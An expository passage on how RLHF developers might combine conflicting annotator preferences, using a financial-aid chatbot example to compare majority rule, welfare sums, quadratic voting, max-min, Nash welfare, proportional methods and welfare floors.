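So far we have assumed that people report honestly. Paid contractors may have little reason to misreport, since the chatbot's behaviour hardly affects them. But people who will use the chatbot have a reason to exaggerate if stronger preferences count for more.

In a group of 100 students, honest ratings add up to 20 for the aid information and 8 for other content. A high-income student who claims a utility of 1 instead of 0.1 adds 0.9 to the total for other content, so 14 such students are enough to reverse the result. The low-income students can't offset this by exaggerating too, because their ratings are already at the top of the scale. If everyone exaggerates, the rating becomes a majority vote.

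People can also exaggerate when the developer infers intensity from behaviour. An annotator who knows how the method works can appear more certain by clicking faster or picking the same side every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous even without deception.

### Making intensity costly to claim

One remedy is to make people give something up when they claim to care a lot. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, people buy votes with credits, and n votes on a question cost n² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, and the tenth 19 more. People buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so the number they buy is roughly proportional to how much they care about the question.

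Suppose a vote is worth 20 credits to a low-income student and 2 to a high-income student, in proportion to their stakes. A low-income student buys ten votes and stops, because the eleventh would cost 21 credits. A high-income student buys one. The aid information wins by 200 votes to 80, the same ratio as the welfare totals of 20 and 8. A high-income student who bought ten votes to exaggerate their preference would pay 100 credits for votes worth only 20 to them.

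This works only if a credit is worth the same to everyone. If credits are real money, and money is worth five times as much to low-income students, a vote is worth only 4 credits to them. They buy two votes each, and the aid information loses 40 to 80. Developers could instead give everyone an equal budget of artificial credits to spend across many questions. Each person's votes would then show how important a question is compared with their other concerns, so someone with ten urgent concerns would have less to spend on each than someone with one.

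Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, work similarly but without prices. Everyone gets one vote per question but can save votes for later. Suppose there are five questions, and the low-income students care only about the one on financial aid. If they each cast all five votes on it and the high-income students each cast one, the aid information wins by 100 votes to 80. The high-income students could still win by casting two votes each, but they would have to give up a vote on another question.

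Both methods require the developer to know who is voting. With quadratic voting, someone with ten accounts could buy one vote with each and get ten votes for 10 credits instead of 100.

### What honest voting rules give up

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider rules that use no payments or credits and under which nobody can gain by lying. They show that each such rule is equivalent to offering every person a menu of possible model behaviours. A person's menu depends only on what the others report, and the rule must pick that person's favourite from it. This limits how much the rule can use information about how strongly people care. If all of a person's utilities were ten times as large, their favourite would be the same, so the rule couldn't respond to the change (unless several behaviours were tied). A menu could still let people trade influence on one question for influence on another.

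The rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues construct use even less information, only which side each person takes on each query. Their main example, random dictatorship, follows one annotator, drawn at random with probabilities fixed in advance. Annotators cannot gain by lying under this rule, but its worst-case welfare loss is unbounded.

A case with two options shows why, if each person gets zero utility from their less preferred option and everyone is equally likely to be drawn. Random dictatorship then picks the option with higher welfare with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. If those people are a majority, the rule delivers at least half of the best achievable welfare. If they are a minority and the other side has almost nothing at stake, the fraction it delivers is only slightly more than the minority's share of the population, which is a fifth for a minority of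 20% and a hundredth for one of 1%. Majority rule would do even worse here, because it would never pick the minority's option. Random dictatorship looks worse still if we measure welfare as the gain over a coin toss, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, because that gain can be negative.

Choosing different probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because every set of fixed probabilities fails badly for some population as long as welfare counts more than one person. A developer could draw people who care more with higher probability, but if the probabilities depended on what people reported, people would again benefit from exaggerating how much they care.

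Wojtowicz and colleagues examined four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and generally found no conflict between an intense minority and a nearly indifferent majority. However, they estimated preferences by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, so they would not have detected a minority that cared a great deal but chose inconsistently.

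## Should greater welfare outweigh greater numbers?

In the grant example, 80 of 100 students would rather see other content, and the other 20 would gain much more from the aid information. Even a developer who knew every student's stake would have to decide whether stakes should matter. There are serious arguments for siding with either group.

### The case for counting heads

The best-known formal argument for majority rule is a theorem about choices between two options, x and y. Each person votes +1 for x, −1 for y, or 0 if they are indifferent, and a rule turns the list of votes into a group decision, which is also +1, −1 or 0 (a tie). Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the problem in this form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

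- Decisiveness: every list of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and someone moves towards x, then x wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the sides are equal, reversing every vote leaves the numbers unchanged but must reverse the result, so the result is a tie. If x has more votes, making its surplus supporters indifferent would produce a tie, and x wins as soon as one of them changes back to supporting it.

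Every other rule for counting votes breaks one of these conditions. Giving low-income students extra votes breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for change breaks neutrality. Schmitz and Tröger's coin toss after a 3–2 vote breaks positive responsiveness if we treat the toss as a tie.

However, May's theorem covers only rules that use the direction of people's votes. If a rule may also use comparable utilities, adding them up satisfies natural versions of all four conditions. For example, swapping two students' utilities doesn't change the total, so the rule treats the students alike. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether to use information about stakes when we have it.

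Defenders of majority rule can offer two reasons to ignore that information. First, equal votes give everyone an equal say. Low-income students don't have to prove they need help, and nobody tells high-income students that their preferences matter a tenth as much. Second, comparing people's utilities may be impossible, since we can't observe other people's minds. The economist Lionel Robbins made this objection influential in the 1930s.

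Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we compare different people's utility all the time. Someone who can't use a concert ticket may give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Such a judgement can be wrong without being meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that we are especially likely to be wrong about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. That is a serious concession for a company judging the needs of millions of strangers.

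According to the argument from equal say, a vote is a fair procedure whatever the outcome, so the argument doesn't depend on whether we can compare utilities. But someone who defends majority rule this way can't also claim that the majority's choice does the most good.

### The case for adding up benefits

In 1955, John Harsanyi published a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities, with utility measured through gambles. If a student is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, the guaranteed outcome has a utility of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Economists call this von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

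Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises in terms of what is better for each person and better overall:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys it too.
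- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is a ranking by a weighted sum,

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

These premises conflict with majority rule in a modified version of the grant example. Suppose five students will use the chatbot and exactly one, with each equally likely, will need financial aid. That student would gain 1 from the aid information, and the other four would each gain 0.1 from other content. Before anyone knows who needs aid, each student can expect 1/5 × 1 = 0.2 from the aid information and 4/5 × 0.1 = 0.08 from other content. The aid information is better for all five, so it is better overall. Yet whoever turns out to need aid will lose the vote by four to one. If the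 majority's choice were better overall in each of the five cases, expected utility theory would imply that it was also better before anyone knew which case applied. The premises therefore rule out treating the majority's choice as better in every case.

In the original example, the students already know who needs aid, so they don't all prefer the same response. The result then depends on the weights, which the theorem doesn't determine. Other content wins if each high-income student has more than 2.5 times the weight of each low-income student.

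Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explains that classical utilitarianism also needs a symmetry condition that makes the weights equal. Amartya Sen objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem might change with the utility functions being added. Mongin answers with a version of the theorem that covers all possible combinations of utility functions. If the overall ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, the same weights apply to every combination, though they may still be unequal.

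Harsanyi argues for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. The observer's expected utility from a response is the response's average utility across society, so in the grant example the observer prefers the aid information. The thought experiment expresses the idea that a benefit of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. This idea is called equal consideration of interests, and giving everyone an equal vote doesn't guarantee it.

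Critics have challenged both the premises and their interpretation. The economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to the overall ranking. If two people need the same treatment equally and there is only one dose, the equally weighted sum rates tossing a coin no higher than giving the dose to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether utilities measured through gambles measure well-being. A cautious student and a bold one might benefit equally from a grant but accept different gambles to get it. Greaves replies that this dispute is mostly about words, because before decision theory "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning that Harsanyi could have got wrong. Even if that is right, we still need a way to compare different people's scales.

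### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes take the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, to show that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem concerns rules that use only people's rankings of three or more options. No such rule can produce a consistent group ranking for every combination of individual rankings while also meeting three conditions:

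- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority rule fails because it can produce cycles. Borda fails the second condition, which is why removing green from the list of colours could change the order of red and blue. With only two options, majority rule has neither problem, so Arrow's theorem doesn't help us decide what to do in the grant example.

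Arrow's theorem excludes information about how much people gain, so it doesn't show that measuring welfare is impossible. In 1970, Sen examined what happens when we add that information. If each person supplies numerical utilities but the units differ from person to person in unknown ways, the impossibility remains. If the units are comparable, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. It ranks the options consistently, respects unanimous preferences, and compares x and y using only people's utilities for x and y.

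Replacing comparisons with star ratings is therefore not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, unless an extra star means the same for everyone.

### Choosing a common scale

A popular way to put people on the same scale is to give each person's worst response a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. This reverses the result of the grant example. Rescaling multiplies the high-income students' utilities by ten and leaves the other students' utilities unchanged, so other content has the higher average, as it did when every student used the whole rating scale.

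If we add a third response that gives the wrong application deadline and has a utility of −1 for every student, the range of everyone's utilities changes, even though nobody would choose that response. On the new scale, a low-income student gains 0.5 from seeing the aid information instead of other content, while a high-income student loses only about 0.09, so the aid information wins again.

| Scale | Average utility of aid information | Average utility of other content |
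|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 1 for each student, two responses | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 1 for each student, three responses | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Each student's preferences and circumstances are the same in these rows. With two responses, rescaling to 0–1 always gives the same result as majority rule among people who have a preference, because each of them has a stake of 1. With more responses, the result can depend on an option that nobody wants.

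As Harsanyi points out, we need to compare people to know whether their utilities are in the same units. Rescaling instead assumes that the difference between a person's best and worst options matters equally for everyone. This is a moral choice about how much each person's gains should count. It may be reasonable when a developer knows nothing about people's stakes, and it limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating. It is harder to defend when one group plainly has more to lose, as in the grant example.

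### Power in proportion to stakes

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) what a democracy should do when a majority mildly prefers one policy and a minority strongly prefers another. He doubted that constitutional rules could solve this problem of the intense minority. The US Senate, for example, gives extra power to people in small states, who don't necessarily care more about the issue.

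In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Equal votes are then appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Many existing practices fit this principle. For example, only a town's residents vote on its local matters.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that proportional power expresses equal respect better than equal power does. When stakes are very unequal, equal power leaves people with a lot to lose at the mercy of others who are barely affected. To put the principle into practice, they give person i the following voting weight in a choice between x and y:

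weightᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well x serves person i's interests, and the function f can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. If f leaves the numbers unchanged, the weight is the person's stake, and the aid information wins 20 to 8. If everyone votes for what is better for them, the weighted vote ranks options by the sum of f(Iᵢ), so it can't produce a cycle.

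Stake-weighted votes can also prevent outcomes that are worse for everyone. Suppose five students vote on five questions, each of which matters a great deal to a different student. As before, that student gains 1 from one answer and the others gain 0.1 each from the alternative. Majority votes on all five questions leave each student with 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, while weighted votes give each student 1.

Even when we know people's stakes, we may still need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we often know roughly how much a decision affects people but not which option is better for them. A company may know that low-income students have more at stake in advice about financial aid without knowing how they want the chatbot to give it. Since the weights on votes don't depend on what people report, nobody can gain influence by exaggerating their stakes.

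In this proposal, a stake is an effect on a person's interests, and strong feelings alone don't earn extra votes. This differs from Dahl's problem, which is about how intensely people prefer something. Response times and quadratic voting could therefore give the wrong weights, because they measure how much people care. For example, a student who doesn't know the grant exists may show no preference for the aid information but have a lot at stake.

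The proposal's main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as an interest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their measure on a theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, support proportional weights but object that people disagree about justice and should be able to settle that question together. Their objection is especially strong if a private company sets the weights. Angell and Huseby also claim that the proposal would give two equally well-off people the same weight even if the decision affects one of them far more. This doesn't fit the formula above, in which the weight depends on how much the decision changes a person's situation.

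Powerful people could also use the principle to claim more votes for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that countries once restricted voting to property owners partly because people thought only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Angell and Huseby reply that people with more money at stake don't always have a stronger interest. A poor community that could lose a site central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who could lose an investment.

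The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose instead giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they wish. Like quadratic voting, which gives everyone an equal budget of credits, this avoids official judgements about how much each person has at stake. Angell and Huseby object that this proposal equalises votes for their own sake, when the purpose of a vote is to give people control over their own lives.

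### Preferences that should not count

Majority rule and maximizing total welfare can both select an outcome that seems clearly wrong. Suppose a chatbot can write a cruel joke about a named student. Of 100 students, 99 would each gain 0.02 in welfare from reading it, and the target would lose 1. The joke wins by 99 votes to 1, and the total gain of 1.98 exceeds the loss.

Harsanyi would have excluded preferences based on malice or envy from the sum, and Angell and Huseby assume that any plausible way of weighting votes must filter out interests in harming others. If we ignore the 99 students' enjoyment, only the target's loss remains. But applying such a filter requires judging people's motives, and a recorded comparison shows which joke an annotator preferred but not whether they enjoyed its wit or its cruelty.

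Meddling preferences, which are about how other people should live, raise a similar problem. In Sen's example, a prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether to read the book when the other isn't reading it, the prude's choice ranks "nobody reads" above "the prude reads", and the lewd person's choice ranks "the lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd reads", which completes a cycle, so we can't always respect both personal freedom and unanimous preferences.

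Rights can protect people from other people's preferences. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive rights from the principle that power should be proportional to stakes, so if a matter affects only one person, that person should decide. But other people often have something to gain. Thousands of users might enjoy reading one person's medical records, and their total enjoyment could exceed the harm to the patient. Proportional power protects the patient only if the users' curiosity doesn't count as a stake. A more direct approach is to exclude responses that violate rights and use votes or welfare to choose among the rest.

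### When annotators disagree about facts

Annotators can disagree about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is safe, even when they want the same thing. In that case, the number of people on each side is evidence of which side is right, and the minority may be wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when one of two answers is correct and each annotator independently has the same chance p of choosing it. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

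| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

We can also work out how strongly a particular vote supports an answer. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With p = 0.6, a 4–1 vote gives odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Knowing more makes an annotator more likely to be right, but having more at stake doesn't. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and the others 60%, the expert's judgement should outweigh that of seven others combined.

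Stakes still affect what the chatbot should do with the answer. After a 4–1 vote that a dose is safe, there is a 23% chance that it is unsafe. That chance of error might be acceptable for a trivia question, but not for medical advice.

The theorem also depends on annotators making independent errors. If they all rely on the same misleading website, adding more of them hardly helps. In the grant example, suppose the company asks which response would help low-income students most. High-income annotators may all underestimate the cost of college for the same reason, so a large majority could confidently choose the wrong response. In this case, the low-income minority has better evidence as well as more at stake.

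A developer can ask whether the disagreement would remain if everyone had the same information and understood it. If it would, the annotators have different interests or values, and the jury theorem doesn't apply.

### What annotators are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to assess. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about a community's preferences. Under the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves. Each role calls for a different pool of annotators and a different way to handle disagreement.

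| Role | Who should annotate | How to treat an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | As noise around the designers' view, so a majority label usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As evidence for one answer, so a majority label usually suffices |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative group, or people who know the community's views well | As information to keep, since the split is what the developer wants to measure |
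| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle fairly, with majority rule as a starting point |

Welfare fits best under evidence about preferences in this scheme, rather than as a separate role, because a developer who wants to maximise welfare needs to learn how much people would gain. Even an accurate record of an 80/20 split doesn't provide that information. In the grant example, a company that treats its customers as a source of evidence should try to find out how much they have at stake, while one that gives them authority has a reason to accept their vote. Coyne adds that majority rule has a stronger claim when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Low-income students who lose every vote about college advice don't have that reason to accept the result.

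Mixing these roles can cause problems for developers. When OpenAI's researchers screened annotators for InstructGPT, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That makes sense under the extension model. But a company that screened annotators this way couldn't claim that their majority represented the public, because it would have removed many of the people who disagreed with its researchers.

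Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. Designers can decide on the chatbot's tone, evidence should settle whether a dose is correct, and a representative group should decide how to handle political controversies. The boundaries are hard to draw. For example, Coyne applies the authority model to whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, while acknowledging that there is a fact of the matter. A public vote could legitimately decide whether the chatbot discusses elections, but not which answer is true.

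With separate procedures, the developer must also combine several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for offensiveness. Coyne suggests applying the same three models to the choice of weights. Someone must then decide whether the designers, the evidence or the public should determine the weights.

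## What do different ways of weighting majority and minority raters choose?

Whoever sets the weights, the choice of rule determines how often each group gets its way. To compare rules, let the chatbot in the grant example show the aid information with probability p and other content the rest of the time. A low-income student can then expect a gain of p, and a high-income student a gain of 0.1 × (1 − p). Welfare is

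W = 0.2 × p + 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.12 × p,

so it rises steadily with p.

| Rule | p | Gain per low-income student | Gain per high-income student | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Max-min on gains | 1/11 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Nash welfare, or a randomly drawn rater | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.104 |
| Highest welfare that leaves the majority half its best outcome | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
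| Utilitarian (highest welfare) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |

The max-min rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Nash welfare multiplies everyone's gains together instead of adding them. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product to analyse bargaining. Nash welfare differs from Nash learning (NLHF), which would show other content every time.

### Why max-min helps the low-income students so little

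Max-min barely improves on majority rule here, although people often recommend it to protect minorities. At p = 0 the low-income students gain nothing, so max-min raises p. They have so much at stake that their gain equals that of the high-income students when p is only 1/11. Max-min stops there because the high-income students would gain less than the low-income students at any higher p.

With two opposed groups, the max-min solution is

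p = high-income stake / (low-income stake + high-income stake).

The probability that a group sees its preferred response is proportional to the other group's stake. If the low-income students gained 2 from the aid information instead of 1, p, the probability of showing it, would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. If the high-income students gained only 0.001 from other content, p would fall to 0.1%, so a group that hardly cares can see its preferred response almost every time.

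The size of the groups does not affect p. We can see what this implies by comparing max-min with multi-objective RLHF, which *MPO* (2025) also describes and in which the developer adds up the groups' rewards using weights that sum to 1. In the grant example, a weighted sum favours the aid information whenever the low-income students' weight is above 1/11. Max-min in effect gives them a weight of exactly 1/11, at which the two responses tie. This is less than half their share of the population.

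Favouring equal gains more strongly makes things worse for the low-income students. Summing the square roots of everyone's gains, which favours equality mildly, gives p = 0.38. Nash welfare, which favours it more strongly, gives 0.2, and max-min gives 0.09.

All of this assumes that we compare gains over each group's worse response. Other comparisons lead to other answers:

| What max-min compares | p | Welfare |
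|---|---|---|
| Gain over the group's worse response | 1/11 | 0.091 |
| Gain as a share of the group's best outcome | 1/2 | 0.140 |
| Loss compared with the group's best outcome | 10/11 | 0.189 |
| Overall wellbeing, if high-income students start at least 1 unit better off | 1 | 0.200 |

In the second row, the low-income students get a share p of their best outcome and the high-income students get 1 − p, so the rule gives each group half, regardless of how much each has at stake. In the third row, the low-income students lose 1 − p and the high-income students lose 0.1 × p, so keeping the larger loss as small as possible protects the low-income students, who have more at stake.

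The last row is probably closest to what people mean by putting the worst off first. Someone who can't afford college is worse off than someone who can, whatever either gains from a chatbot. If the high-income students start D units better off, max-min on overall wellbeing gives p = (D + 0.1) / 1.1, capped at 1. A starting difference of half a unit raises p to 55%.

### Training a chatbot for the worst-off group

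*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the max-min rule into a training method. The developer chooses the number of groups and gives each one its own reward model. An algorithm then assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each model to its group's choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The data must link each annotator's choices together, but they don't need to include group labels.

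Then, at each step of chatbot training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority (80%) liked positive reviews, and the minority liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This conflict is easy to resolve because one review can please both groups, whereas neither response in the grant example does.

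A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted the choices of the group that would later become the minority with 70% accuracy. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained chatbot's answers to those of the original model. These are the results for one of three pairs of groups:

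| Training | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, its advantage for group B was 8 percentage points for this pair and 2 to 3 points for the other two. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

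A badly served minority is harder to help when it is also small in the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review test with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's choices, so a small group gets an unreliable model, and training then maximises the wrong score.

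Their alternative learns from the whole dataset which features matter to everyone, and uses each group's own choices only to weight those features. They tested it on film reviews, where the majority's and minority's preferences differed slightly, and on maths problems, where the minority mostly wanted answers that guide the reader with questions. The scores below measure how well each method served the minority.

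| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: shared features | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but on the maths task it did slightly worse at minority shares of 15% and 20%. A group with enough data of its own may be better off with a separate reward model.

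Neither method can identify who is worst off from comparisons alone. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a group's choices determine its rewards only up to a constant. If we add 1 to every high-income reward, the model predicts the same choices, but the max-min solution moves from p = 1/11 to p = 1. They get a definite answer by restricting the form of the reward function. This makes the groups' rewards mathematically comparable, but it gives us no reason to think that the group with the lowest reward has the lowest wellbeing.

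### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules aim to give each group influence in line with its numbers. A randomly drawn rater does this directly, so the aid information appears 20% of the time. Nash welfare gets there by a different route. Taking the logarithm of the product, we maximise

0.2 × log(p) + 0.8 × log(0.1 × (1 − p)).

The best p is 0.2. The stake of 0.1 only adds a constant, so changing it, or the other group's stake, would not change p. This makes Nash welfare useful when we can't compare utilities between people, but it also means Nash welfare gives no extra weight to a group that has more to lose on a single question.

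The two rules give different results when there are several questions. Suppose students also ask about studying abroad, where each high-income student gains 1 from one answer and each low-income student gains 0.1 from the other. If the chatbot follows a random rater on both questions, a low-income student can expect 0.22 in total and a high-income student 0.88. Nash welfare gives each group its preferred answer on the question it cares about most, so everyone gets 1. Max-min and the utilitarian rule choose the same answers as Nash welfare here. Majority rule gives each high-income student 1.1 and each low-income student nothing.

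Following a random rater requires knowing each person's favourite, which is hard to work out from anonymous comparisons of many responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, found a way to approximate it. They start from each response's worst result:

u(x) = the lowest win rate of x against any other response.

Anyone whose favourite is x picks it in every comparison, so the share of people who like x best is at most u(x). The method shows each response with a probability proportional to u(x). With only two responses, u(x) is the vote share, so p is 0.2 in the grant example. In the colour example, the worst result is 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green. These figures again match the share of people who rank each colour first.

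The approximation can overrate compromises. In the earlier example with three partisan answers and a neutral one that everyone ranks second, u is 1/3 for each partisan answer and 2/3 for the neutral one, so the method shows each partisan answer 20% of the time and the neutral one 40% of the time. If people get almost nothing from their second choice, welfare is 0.20, compared with 0.33 for always showing one partisan answer and almost nothing for NLHF.

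Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share and always pick the Condorcet winner. If the Condorcet winner appears every time, people with other favourites get nothing. Their method therefore includes a setting k that lets the developer move between the two aims:

probability of x ∝ u(x) × exp(k × u(x)).

At k = 0 the method is proportional, and as k grows it approaches the Condorcet winner. In the grant example, the aid information appears 12% of the time at k = 1 and 1.2% of the time at k = 5. Because u is computed only from win rates, stakes don't affect the result at any value of k, and in this example raising k only reduces welfare.

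In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and NLHF chose films that people preferred to a random pick 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. But the proportional method gave every group of people with the same favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, on average over repeated runs, while RLHF and NLHF gave some groups nothing. In tests on a small language model, ordinary preference training (DPO) was about as proportional as the proportional method, so this advantage has not yet been shown in chatbots.

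### Averaging everyone's preferences

Another approach is to build a model of each person and then average the models. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each participant's model is a preference vector, a list of weights on features of the outcome. The car scores each option with the average vector and picks the higher-scoring one.

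Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for a population with two groups. Everyone within a group has the same vector, and the angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. They found that the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. Their formulas give these results for a minority of 20%:

| Angle between the groups | Share of choices on which they disagree | Share of those disputes the minority wins |
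|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

The minority does worst when the groups disagree most. At 180°, when they disagree about everything, it never wins.

The minority can win few disputes without any loss of welfare. With an 80/20 split, the average vector favours the minority's choice when the minority's score difference is more than four times the majority's. This is also the condition for that choice to give higher welfare, so averaging would maximise welfare if the scores measured people's true stakes. But in the model that Feffer and colleagues studied, every vector has a length of 1. Like rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, this removes any overall difference in how much the groups have at stake, so averaging would pick other content in the grant example.

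Averaging also gives people a reason to lie. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that if both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

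If the system makes many decisions, a voting rule can instead spread the wins among voters over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on Moral Machine data. It used a model of each country's preferences as a voter because 13 comparisons per person were too few for accurate individual models. Approval voting and a single combined model agreed in 84% of rounds, and both agreed with the five proportional rules less often than with each other. This shows that proportional rules change the decisions, but it doesn't show whether the changes benefit the people affected.

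### Setting a floor

A developer can also maximise welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build such guarantees into training when utilities are weighted sums of features. One of their guarantees is that nobody is worse off than if the system chose at random. In the grant example, this means p can't exceed 0.5, which leaves the high-income students half of their best outcome.

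They prove that a floor has the same effect as extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the grant example, the high-income students start with a total weight of 0.8. The extra weight η has to make the two responses equally good:

0.2 × 1 = (0.8 + η) × 0.1, so η = 1.2.

The floor therefore raises the high-income group's weight from 0.8 to 2, as if each high-income student counted 2.5 times as much as a low-income student. At these weights, every value of p gives the same weighted total, and the floor sets p to 0.5.

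Here the floor protects the majority, because maximising welfare already favours the minority. If the low-income students gained only 0.3 from the aid information, the floor would protect them instead. Other content would then have the higher welfare, at 0.08 against 0.06, so without a floor the chatbot would never show the aid information. The same floor would raise p to 0.5 and reduce welfare to 0.07. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that stricter floors lower average welfare on real preference data.

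Developers can adjust how much protection a floor gives. Suppose each person may end up worse off than under a random choice by at most a fraction ε of the most they could gain over it. In the grant example, p is then (1 + ε) / 2, so ε = 0.2 gives p = 0.6 and a welfare of 0.152. There is also a limit to how much protection a floor can give, because with two opposed groups and one question, no p can give both groups more than half of their best outcome.

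A floor can also be set at what a random rater would give each person. With the grant question alone, only p = 0.2 meets this floor, since any change makes one group worse off. With the question about studying abroad included, the chatbot can give each group the answer it cares about most, because each group then gets 1, which is above the floors of 0.22 and 0.88. Floors work better when they cover many decisions together, since a group can then lose on a minor decision and win on an important one.

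### Giving people different answers

So far every student has faced the same p. If the chatbot instead shows the aid information to low-income students and other content to high-income students, welfare is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

No single policy for all students can do better than 0.20. Both groups get their best outcome, so there is no trade-off between them.

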